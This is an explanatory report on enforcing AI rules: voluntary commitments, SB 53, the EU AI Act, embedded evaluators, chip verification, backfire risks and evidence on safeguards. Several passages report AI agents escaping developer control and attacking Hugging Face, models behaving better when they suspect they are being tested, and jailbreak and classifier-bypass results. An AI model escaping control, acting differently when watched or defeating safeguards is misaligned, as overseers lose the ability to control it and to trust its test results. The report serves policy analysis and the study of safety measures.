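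Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

| Company | Share of the 30 questions satisfied |
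|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. Protection of model weights scored lowest, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only 17% matches the company scores it reports.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

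We can't simply use the 53% as the compliance rate in the chain. A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason to say little about how. Other scores were too high. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies got full scores because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

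The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would surely have done anyway to attract customers. The companies that signed first averaged 69% and the second group averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so nobody collected the information needed to tell whether they changed what companies did.

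Companies have since made more detailed promises in *safety frameworks*, documents in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if a model has them. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), at least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. There is some evidence that companies act on them. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported stronger protections for new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. It is less clear how well such protections work, since attackers given ten attempts still got past models' safeguards about half the time.

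A company can also rewrite its framework when a promise becomes hard to keep. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must announce the change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready, arguing that stopping would do little good while others carried on. That may well be true, but it means the promise was weakest in the situation it was made for.

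### Enforcement in California

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. *Trust but Verify* describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, while giving the state the means to check their claims. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

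The first public dispute over compliance concerns OpenAI. In its framework, the company says it will assign every new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such tiers for three releases between June and September 2026. OpenAI had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not assess loss of control. The company told Nolan and Forlini it was "confident" that it had complied.

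A watchdog could spot this breach, if it is one, because anyone can look for a missing rating in a published document. But the Midas Project can't take the company to court, because only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation (law firm McGuireWoods, 2025). The law may also encourage companies to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one.

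In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

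No court has ruled on these claims yet. If they are right, voluntary disclosure missed about two thirds of the incidents, and the company was slow to notice the most serious one. The state also had trouble getting the facts, even though it had the power to demand them. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this claim as an accusation of obstruction.

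The fines are small for companies of this size. If regulators catch half of all breaches and a company cares only about money, a $1 million fine deters it only from breaches worth less than $500,000 to it. The unfair-competition law allows only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how many violations the court counts. Bonta has also asked for an order to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and to stop them, which a company may fear far more than the fines. In August OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

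### Enforcement in the European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes, restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the main powers. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion. If regulators caught half of all breaches, a fine of that size would deter any breach worth less than $750 million to the company.

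Detection is the weaker point. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. OpenAI reportedly did notify the EU under the Act, so his complaint may be about the timing of the notice.

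On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the makers of models that pose "systemic risk", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reports in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could matter more than its own inspectors if employees use them. Four months is too short to judge the law by the absence of large fines, because the Commission has to establish what a company did before it can punish it.

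### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator who works inside a company can see things the company never publishes. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

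These limits exist for good reasons, since a full account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. But the public can't easily tell whether a redaction protects a secret or spares the company embarrassment. A delay of a few weeks might also hold back a warning until after the company has released the model or used it to help build the next one. One remedy would be to let evaluators send the complete report to a regulator at once and publish a shorter version later.

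Evaluators can also miss what the company misses. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI's monitoring failed to reveal the attack for days, an evaluator who read the same logs might have known no more than the staff. An evaluator who can examine the monitoring system and try to defeat it is therefore more useful than one who only reads its output.

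These evaluators also can't stop anything. They work by agreement with the company, which can presumably decline to renew it. Karpf pointed out that government penalties make bank supervisors effective, and these evaluators have no such penalties behind them.

### What an agreement between states adds

A government can search a company's offices and fine it, but it can't do either to another government. States that agree to limit AI therefore need another way to detect and deter cheating.

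States in an agreement to limit AI would most fear that one of them would secretly train a model more powerful than the agreement allows. Such a training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centres. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factories, require owners to register them, and compare the register with what they find on site. Satellite images, electricity use and waste heat can reveal large data centres that a state hasn't declared, and spies and whistleblowers may reveal others.

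Inspectors who find the chips still need to know what they are being used for. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed that each chip occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was training, and that its owner keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the snapshots matched the records. If a secret run uses 1% of the registered chips and inspectors examine 300 of them, the chance that they pick at least one of the run's chips is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Very few inspections are needed even if there are millions of chips, but the method works only if the owner can't tamper with the snapshots. It also misses chips that nobody registered, which is why it is important to count chips at the factory.

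Detection deters a state only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose breaking the agreement is worth 100 to a state. If the other states have a 50% chance of discovering the breach, the penalty must be more than 200 to deter it. If the chance is 90%, a penalty of just over 111 is enough. The other states could cut off its supply of chips, impose trade sanctions or resume their own AI development. All of these also hurt the states that impose them, so the threat may not be believable.

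Quick detection can matter even more if a three-month lead might be decisive, as Aschenbrenner fears. If a secret training run takes three months and inspectors find it in the fourth, the state that ran it may already be too strong to punish. An agreement could set its limits well below any level that anyone considers decisive, so that a state that cheated would need a long time to reach that level. Lower limits would mean giving up more of AI's benefits, and the states would have to agree on where the dangerous level is.

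Verification also reassures states that want to comply. Two governments might each prefer a joint slowdown to a race but race anyway because neither can see what the other is doing. Good inspections could help them even if penalties were modest.

### The case that AI rules are enforceable

Frontier AI development depends on equipment that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML alone supplies the machines that print their finest circuits. A few governments could therefore control the supply. For the largest training runs, chips come close to being the kind of bottleneck that enriched uranium is for bombs, although Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI.

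The data centres are also hard to hide. A site with 100,000 top chips of the 2023 generation draws around 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes, and needs power lines, cooling equipment and months of construction. Few companies can afford one, so a regulator has far fewer places to inspect than a tax office or a food safety agency. OpenAI's agents attacked another company and were found out within days, which suggests that some failures come to light even when the developer's own monitoring misses them.

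On this view, enforcement has a poor record so far because laws are weak and budgets are small. SB 53 lets developers write their own rules, and the EU has had its powers for only four months. Neither case yet shows what a government could do if it used its control over chips.

### The case that they are not

The computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve six times in four years, and a model that once took 100,000 chips to train would take fewer than 1,600. Those chips would draw about 2.5 megawatts and fit easily in an ordinary warehouse. Better chips would reduce the number further. A law that applies above a fixed amount of computing, as SB 53 does, would by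 then miss new models as capable as the ones it was written to cover.

Most people who want a dangerous model won't need to train one, because they can modify an open-weight model outside the developer's control. Bengio and colleagues found that such models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Thieves could also copy a closed model's weights, and most of the companies that signed the White House commitments published no evidence of how they protect their weights. Inspectors cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

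Smugglers evade even the controls on chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for a large secret training run if one buyer could gather them in one place, but doing so is much harder than smuggling them a few at a time.

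Rivalry between governments makes all of these problems worse. The governments that could enforce a limit on AI also hope to gain from AI. A government that thinks it is in a race has reason to overlook breaches by its own companies and to suspect that its rivals are doing the same. Control of the chip supply is little help, because the countries that have it are on one side of the rivalry and the other side is working to replace them as suppliers.

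### Which rules the two cases apply to

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different rules in mind. Chips and data centres make it feasible to enforce a limit on the largest training runs for some years, at least against companies whose own governments support the limit. But because models spread, keeping a particular ability in a few hands indefinitely is close to hopeless. A ban on training models above a certain size could therefore work for several years and still fail to stop those models' abilities from eventually spreading.

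How useful those years would be depends on what people do with them. A limit that adds two years before a model can design biological weapons may prevent an attack if governments use the time to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. If governments do nothing, the same attack may come two years later.

Rivalry between states is harder to assess because the evidence is about intentions. A trial inspection would help more than further argument. The United States and China could each declare one large data centre, let the other's inspectors check its chips against its records, and have their own experts try to hide a training run in it. If the inspectors missed the run, both governments would learn that the method was inadequate before they relied on it.

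## When would a measure increase the risk it is meant to reduce?

A measure backfires when people respond to it in ways that add more risk than it removes, and no estimate of the danger, however high, can justify such a measure.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵, so the total risk is 9.6%. Four of them sign an agreement and each halve their risk to 1%, while the fifth does not sign.

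| Risk from the fifth developer | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 2% (unchanged) | 5.9% |
| 4% | 7.8% |
| 5.9% | 9.6% |
| 8% | 11.6% |

The agreement increases overall risk once the fifth developer's risk passes about 5.9%. Each of the four signatories cuts its risk by one percentage point, so the fifth developer's risk has to rise by roughly four points to offset this. If its risk only doubles, the agreement still achieves about half the reduction it otherwise would. To show that the agreement does harm, a critic therefore has to show that the fifth developer's risk would rise by more than about four points, since a smaller rise only makes the agreement less effective.

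### Work moves to less careful developers

The fifth developer might become more dangerous by taking over work that the others give up. Suppose the four signatories halve their risk by doing half as much dangerous work. A share m of the work they give up moves to the fifth developer, which takes k times as much risk as they do for the same amount of work. The agreement backfires if m × k is more than about 1, so k has to be more than about 2 if half of the work moves, and more than about 10 if a tenth of it moves.

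Precautions that don't change a company's output, such as better protection for model weights, leave less business for competitors outside the rules to take over. The risk also depends on whether a law applies where companies build AI or where they sell it. The EU's AI Act covers any company that sells a model in Europe, so a company can't escape the law by moving its laboratory unless it also gives up its European customers.

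There is little evidence on whether safety laws drive AI work abroad, because the main ones are new and fairly cheap to obey. American controls on chip exports have certainly moved some of it abroad. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Chinese companies turned to foreign data centres after the controls began in 2022, and quotes an analyst's estimate that those centres now supply roughly 30% of the companies' AI computing power. Companies will evidently move work across borders if a rule denies them something essential, but a testing law that adds a few per cent to their costs gives them much less reason to move.

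### A pause ends in a sprint

If companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips and improving their methods, their first model after the pause can be a bigger advance over the previous one. For example, if a developer's computing power doubles every year and it pauses for two years, its next model can use four times as much as its last. The developer will have skipped the model in between, which might have revealed a problem while it was still small.

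Even so, the larger model arrives no earlier than it would have without the pause. The pause increases risk only if the sudden jump adds more risk than the extra time removes. Suppose two ordinary steps carry a 2% risk each, or about 4% together, while one double step carries 6%. Safety research during the pause would then have to cut that 6% by a third to leave the total risk unchanged.

Nobody has observed this effect, because the leading developers have never paused for long. The worry applies more to one long pause than to Amodei's proposal of a short waiting period before each new generation, since waiting periods preserve the intermediate steps. Governments could also limit the size of the first training run after a pause.

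### People take more risk because they feel protected

The best-studied claim of this kind concerns cars. From 1966 the American government required manufacturers to fit seat belts and other safety devices. The economist Sam Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers who felt safer took more risks. He found that the rules had led to more accidents, though less harmful ones, and he found no overall reduction in deaths.

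Robertson (1977) challenged this in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, citing several studies in which seat belts and federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but a far larger direct benefit from the safety devices.

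Cohen and Einav published a better test in 2003, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. Belts can't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die as more drivers buckle up. Using data from every American state for 1983–1997, Cohen and Einav found that belt use had no significant effect on these deaths. Some earlier studies had found that belt use and deaths rose together, but people are also more likely to wear a belt when the roads are dangerous. The link disappeared once Cohen and Einav allowed for this.

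Raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save an estimated 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. That was well below the government's figure of 5,536, so the official estimate was too optimistic, but the law didn't backfire. To cancel the gain, careless driving would have had to increase deaths among people outside cars, which were about 5,000 a year, by 30–60%. Peltzman now calls his original study "a primitive piece of work". In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says his critics accept the theory of an offsetting response and dispute only its size.

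Some AI users find safeguards reassuring. Participants in *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of AI agents, tended to read security alerts as a sign that the system was trustworthy. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested an extension that flags risks in chatbots' answers. As its designers intended, people came to see the answers as less consistently correct. But five participants trusted the chatbot more afterwards, and four of them linked this to the extension's reassurance or to the absence of a warning. Explanations can have a similar effect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which the mere presence of an explanation could make people rely too much on an AI system.

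Other safeguards do very little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. The more explicit labels made people see the chatbot as less objective but hardly changed its influence on them. All these studies concern ordinary conversations and tasks, so they are weak evidence about catastrophes.

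The same mechanism could matter more among developers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that people will adjust their use of AI to how safe it is. It treats AI that behaves well enough to be attractive as a greater concern than AI that misbehaves too often to be useful. A partial fix could therefore lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. If the fix halves the danger of each use but triples the number of uses, the total danger rises by half. Safety research can also make AI more capable and so bring the danger closer, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out.

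*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more extreme argument, comparing AI to a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk on her hands improves her grip, so she falls from higher up. By the same logic, a safeguard that postpones AI's first failure until the systems are more powerful makes that failure worse. This follows if failure is certain and the safeguard can only delay it. But a safeguard may also prevent the failure, or give people time to develop a better safeguard. Current safeguards also haven't prevented all the smaller failures that people could learn from. For example, the attack on Hugging Face happened despite them, and it helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown.

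### Developers become more secretive

A law that punishes companies for what they disclose gives them a reason to disclose less, or to avoid looking for problems they would have to report. This would raise the risk only if the missing information would have been useful to someone outside the company and inspectors or whistleblowers could not supply it.

Chip controls are an example of a rule that led to concealment. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an indictment against the owner of a Californian server business. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about who would use them. Before the controls, a Chinese company could have ordered the same chips openly. OpenAI didn't disclose most of the incidents in which it lost control of agents, but that doesn't show that regulation made it secretive, because disclosing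 them was mostly voluntary.

The hidden trade in chips makes it harder to know how much computing power China has, but it is also slower and more expensive than the open trade it replaced. Losing that information is a drawback of the export controls, and it made them backfire only if it mattered more than keeping the chips from China. A safety law can discourage concealment by punishing a concealed incident much more severely than a reported one.

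### Power gathers in fewer hands

Strict rules may leave only a few companies or governments with advanced AI. In the five-developer example, if four developers closed and the fifth stayed at 2%, the total risk would fall from 9.6% to 2%. The measure would increase the risk only if the remaining developer's risk rose above 9.6%, perhaps because it had no rivals to expose its mistakes or because every hospital and power company came to depend on the same flawed model.

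A small group might also use its control of AI to seize power. Whether that counts as backfire depends on which risk the measure was meant to reduce. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected cases in which efforts to reduce one danger created another. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) calls the danger a policy is aimed at the "target risk" and any danger it adds a "countervailing risk". If a licensing law is meant to prevent accidents, the chance that it helps someone seize power is a countervailing risk, and could make the law a bad idea even if there were fewer accidents.

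Airbags both prevented and caused deaths. By 1997, driver-side airbags had saved about 1,500 lives in the United States and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, about one death for every five lives saved. Wiener preferred a "smart" airbag that would protect adults without killing children. An AI law could similarly limit dangerous training runs while giving smaller companies and outside researchers access to existing models.

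Governments have already restricted access to AI in ways that could concentrate power. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an American rule of January 2025 put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models and gave 18 close allies preferential access. The government later withdrew the rule but kept the legal authority behind it, and a subsequent letter required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreigner. These restrictions show that the American government is willing to decide who gets the best AI. There is no good evidence yet on whether that raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe.

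### A weak rule stands in the way of a better one

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Entrenching a weak law does harm only if a better law had a reasonable chance of passing and the weak law considerably reduces that chance.

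Suppose a weak bill would remove 5% of the risk and a strong one 30%. If legislators reject the weak bill, the strong one has a 40% chance of passing later, which gives an expected reduction of 12%. If they pass the weak bill, they get the 5% reduction and still have some chance of the other 25 points. Passing the weak bill leaves more expected risk than rejecting it only if it cuts the strong bill's chance from 40% to below 28%.

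California offers some evidence that weak laws don't always block stronger ones. Within a year of SB 53's passage, even OpenAI asked the state to strengthen it, but the state hasn't yet done so.

A weak rule can also do harm more directly, if it lets one company leave the safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that turns it into a product, such as a medical assistant. In a simple version of the model, with invented numbers, customers pay 4 more for each unit of safety, and the companies share the revenue equally. Each company's cost is the square of the number of units it adds.

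| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Profits (developer, specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3, 3 |
| Product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6, 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, product 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36, 3.36 |

Under the second rule, the developer knows that the law will force the specialist to make the product fairly safe, so it spends nothing on safety itself. The product ends up less safe than it would be with no rule at all. The third rule stops the developer from doing this, and both companies earn more than they would without regulation.

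In the paper, the companies bargain over their shares after learning the rule. Laufer and colleagues show that the harmful effect still occurs in a wide range of cases, provided the developer would have spent something on safety anyway and the specialist would have made a profit. The result comes from a theoretical model, and nobody has measured the effect in a real market. But it suggests that a law should cover developers of general-purpose models as well as the companies that adapt them, as the EU's AI Act does.

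### The disputed record of chip export controls

US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, are the longest test of any strict AI measure. Critics say the controls have backfired. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that the United States is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers. He points to the $47 billion fund that China launched in 2024 to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that keeping China dependent on American technology would be better, though his company earns money from selling chips to China.

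The controls have hurt Chinese developers. After the United States tightened them in November 2026 to stop foreign data centres from serving Chinese clients without a licence, Tencent's president told investors, "It sets everyone back in China". Kok and colleagues add that China's leading chipmaker was already working at 98% of capacity and that DeepSeek faced a wait of more than a year for the latest domestic chips.

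Chinese developers have also adapted to the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with weaker Nvidia chips that complied with the rules of the time, and used efficient methods to make up for part of the difference. This offsets some of the controls' effect, but they backfired only if China is now further ahead than it would have been with all the chips it wanted. It is hard to believe that its models are further ahead, because efficient methods work on good chips too.

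The argument that export controls strengthen China is more plausible for its chip industry, where a protected home market can help new manufacturers. But China set up the first of its three national chip funds in 2014, eight years before the controls. In 2026 Beijing held back approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips, even though the United States had licensed some sales. China might have been less determined to make its own chips if the United States had never imposed controls, but relaxing them now probably wouldn't make China dependent on American chips again.

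Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, puts numbers on the dispute. It models how many times more AI computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030, under looser and stricter controls:

| | China's chip production grows slowly | It grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

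Strict controls give the United States a bigger lead in both columns. They could backfire only if they themselves moved China from the first column to the second. Even if they were the only reason for China's success, the US lead in 2030 would be about five times, the same as under looser controls and slow growth. So by these estimates, if the critics are right, strict controls would leave the 2030 lead roughly unchanged, not reduce it. They would also have given the United States a larger lead in the meantime, peaking at 12 times in 2027 compared with 7 times under looser controls. China might still come out ahead after 2030 because of its stronger chip industry, but the model doesn't cover that period.

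These are rounded projections, and the present figures are uncertain too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect smuggling through third countries and stop banned companies from renting equivalent computing power. The controls do not provide any of these abilities.

A larger American lead is also only a proxy for lower risk. It could allow American companies to slow down, as Amodei hopes, but it could equally encourage them to race and make China less willing to negotiate. The record so far is good evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers, but we can't tell from it whether they made an AI catastrophe less likely.

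### Why backfire is such a popular objection

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including inaction. That version calls for regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do serious harm, but regulation and inaction also create risks. Applied to AI, it would forbid a company to build a powerful model, because the model might escape control, and forbid a government to stop the company, because the model might have cured a disease.

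In his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman found that opponents of reform have repeated the same objections since the French Revolution, a subject he returned to in the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). "Perversity" is the claim that a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect, and "futility" is the claim that it will change nothing. Critics of poor relief said in the 1830s that it created poverty, and critics of the American welfare state said the same in the 1980s. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur, but thought them much rarer than people claim. More often, a side effect cancels part of the benefit, as he expected with seat belts.

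One of Hirschman's examples shows why claims that a measure backfired are worth checking. In 1936 Colombia passed a land reform to help tenants become owners. According to most local accounts, the law hurt tenants because landowners responded by evicting them. Hirschman examined the historical record and concluded that critics had treated the law unfairly and that it had achieved several useful things.

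The popularity of an argument doesn't make it false. Hirschman noted that people of any political camp use these objections when they are out of power. His book also criticises an argument reformers often make, that disaster will follow unless we act at once. People who warn about AI often say something similar, and they may be right, but they also need evidence.

Hirschman's main reason for thinking that perverse effects are rare also applies less well to AI. He argued that governments make policy in small, repeated steps, so they notice harmful effects and correct them. Correction works for a reporting rule, which legislators can amend every year, but it would not help if a measure caused a catastrophe the first time it went wrong.

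### A fair test

Someone who claims that a measure will backfire should be able to say who will respond to it and in what way, how large the response has to be to cancel the benefit, and what evidence suggests that it will be that large. In the five-developer example, the critic has to give some reason to think that the fifth developer's risk will almost triple and that the agreement will be the cause, not just that the developer will race ahead. If the fifth developer's risk was going to reach 6% anyway, the agreement still lowers the total risk from 13.3% to 9.7%.

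Wiener makes the same point about workers who remove asbestos from buildings. The policy adds to their risk only to the extent that this job is more dangerous than the one they would otherwise have had. He also thinks the previous three decades of American risk regulation almost certainly did more good than harm, though he admits this is difficult to prove.

A small chance that a measure will backfire isn't enough reason to reject it. If a law has an 80% chance of cutting the risk by 10% and a 20% chance of raising it by 15%, it cuts the risk by 5% on average. A critic needs to show that the harmful outcome is likely enough, or bad enough, for the law to raise the risk on average.

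People who say that competition will make AI safe without new laws should also have to explain how, by how much, and on what evidence, and so should people who want to remove existing rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments that abandon safety rules to win the AI race give up safety without gaining a lasting lead. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

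Legislators can also prepare for the possibility that they are wrong. They could require regulators to track where companies train their largest models and how many incidents the companies report, and make the law expire after three years unless the legislature renews it. If companies suddenly moved training abroad, or reported fewer incidents while other evidence showed no fall in incidents, legislators would have a reason to change the law before it did much harm.

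## What is known about whether AI safety measures work?

Researchers have measured how well several AI safeguards withstand attack, but nobody has measured how much any of them lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer installs a filter to stop its chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon. Researchers can most easily measure a *proxy outcome*, which stands in for the harm, such as how often people trick the chatbot into answering. It would be more informative to know whether the filter changes people's behaviour, such as whether those it blocks give up or turn to another chatbot. A fall in biological attacks would be the best evidence, but such attacks are so rare that a fall would be almost impossible to detect. The remaining option is to ask experts to estimate the filter's effect on attacks, but their estimates wouldn't come from observing that effect.

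| Evidence | Example | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a proxy outcome | Fewer attacks get past a filter | Real attackers may be more persistent than testers |
| Change in conduct | More suppliers check DNA orders | The checks may miss dangerous orders |
| Change in harm | Fewer epidemics after a law | Something else may have caused the fall |
| Expert judgement | Forecasts with and without a law | Nobody can check the forecasts |

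### How often attacks succeed

In early 2025 Anthropic tested *classifiers*, separate AI models that read users' requests and the chatbot's replies and block anything that looks dangerous. Of 10,000 machine-written attacks, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but they increased the computing power needed by about 24%.

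The classifiers cut the success rate by 95%, but they may stop fewer than 95% of attackers because an attacker can try more than once. If each try had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 50 tries would have about an 89% chance of getting through (1 − 0.956⁵⁰), slightly higher than the chance of success in a single try against the unprotected model. This estimate is pessimistic because a method that fails once will often fail again, and the company can close an account after a few suspicious requests.

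Anthropic then invited the public to break the system. In about a week, 339 people tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four succeeded on all eight, one of them with a single method that worked on every question. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that its staff had found a general method of this kind for every system they had examined. However, finding one took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

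These results suggest that good safeguards make misuse much harder but not impossible. How much that reduces the risk depends on who the attackers are. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would probably stop most angry, unskilled people but not a government's hackers, and it would stop nobody if an expert published the method.

Developers' own tests can also be too easy. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally been tested with attack success rates near zero. They designed attacks for each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless the testers knew how it worked and had time to adapt their attacks.

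Other tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (2026) measures this in biology, using prompts written by specialists. Several AI firms helped pay for its development, though the funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis. A model can refuse nearly every plainly worded request and still comply when someone tries to get around its safeguards, so a high refusal score doesn't imply a low attack success rate.

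Safeguards against loss of control are harder to test because the model may detect that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained models to follow written rules against deception. After the training, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests of OpenAI's o3 model. But the trained models' reasoning also more often included a statement that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better when it did. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

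### Removing dangerous knowledge

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) proposed this after students without scientific training got information relevant to causing a pandemic from chatbots whose safety training was meant to prevent it. It argued that a model can't disclose or reason with information it lacks, and that only users who do research in the affected fields would lose anything.

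The first results came two years later. Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data, and the model's score on a test of this knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score about 25%, so filtering cut the model's lead over guessing by about a third. It did not noticeably harm the model's other abilities.

A team from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute got a stronger result with small models that anyone could download. The result matters because a developer can't install a classifier on someone else's copy. The filtered models resisted learning the missing material even when trained further on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier kinds of protection.

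But the filtered models could still use dangerous information they had never learned if a person or a search tool put it in the prompt, so the 2023 argument was only partly right. The models were also tiny by the standards of 2026, and these experiments can't rule out that a much more capable model could work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

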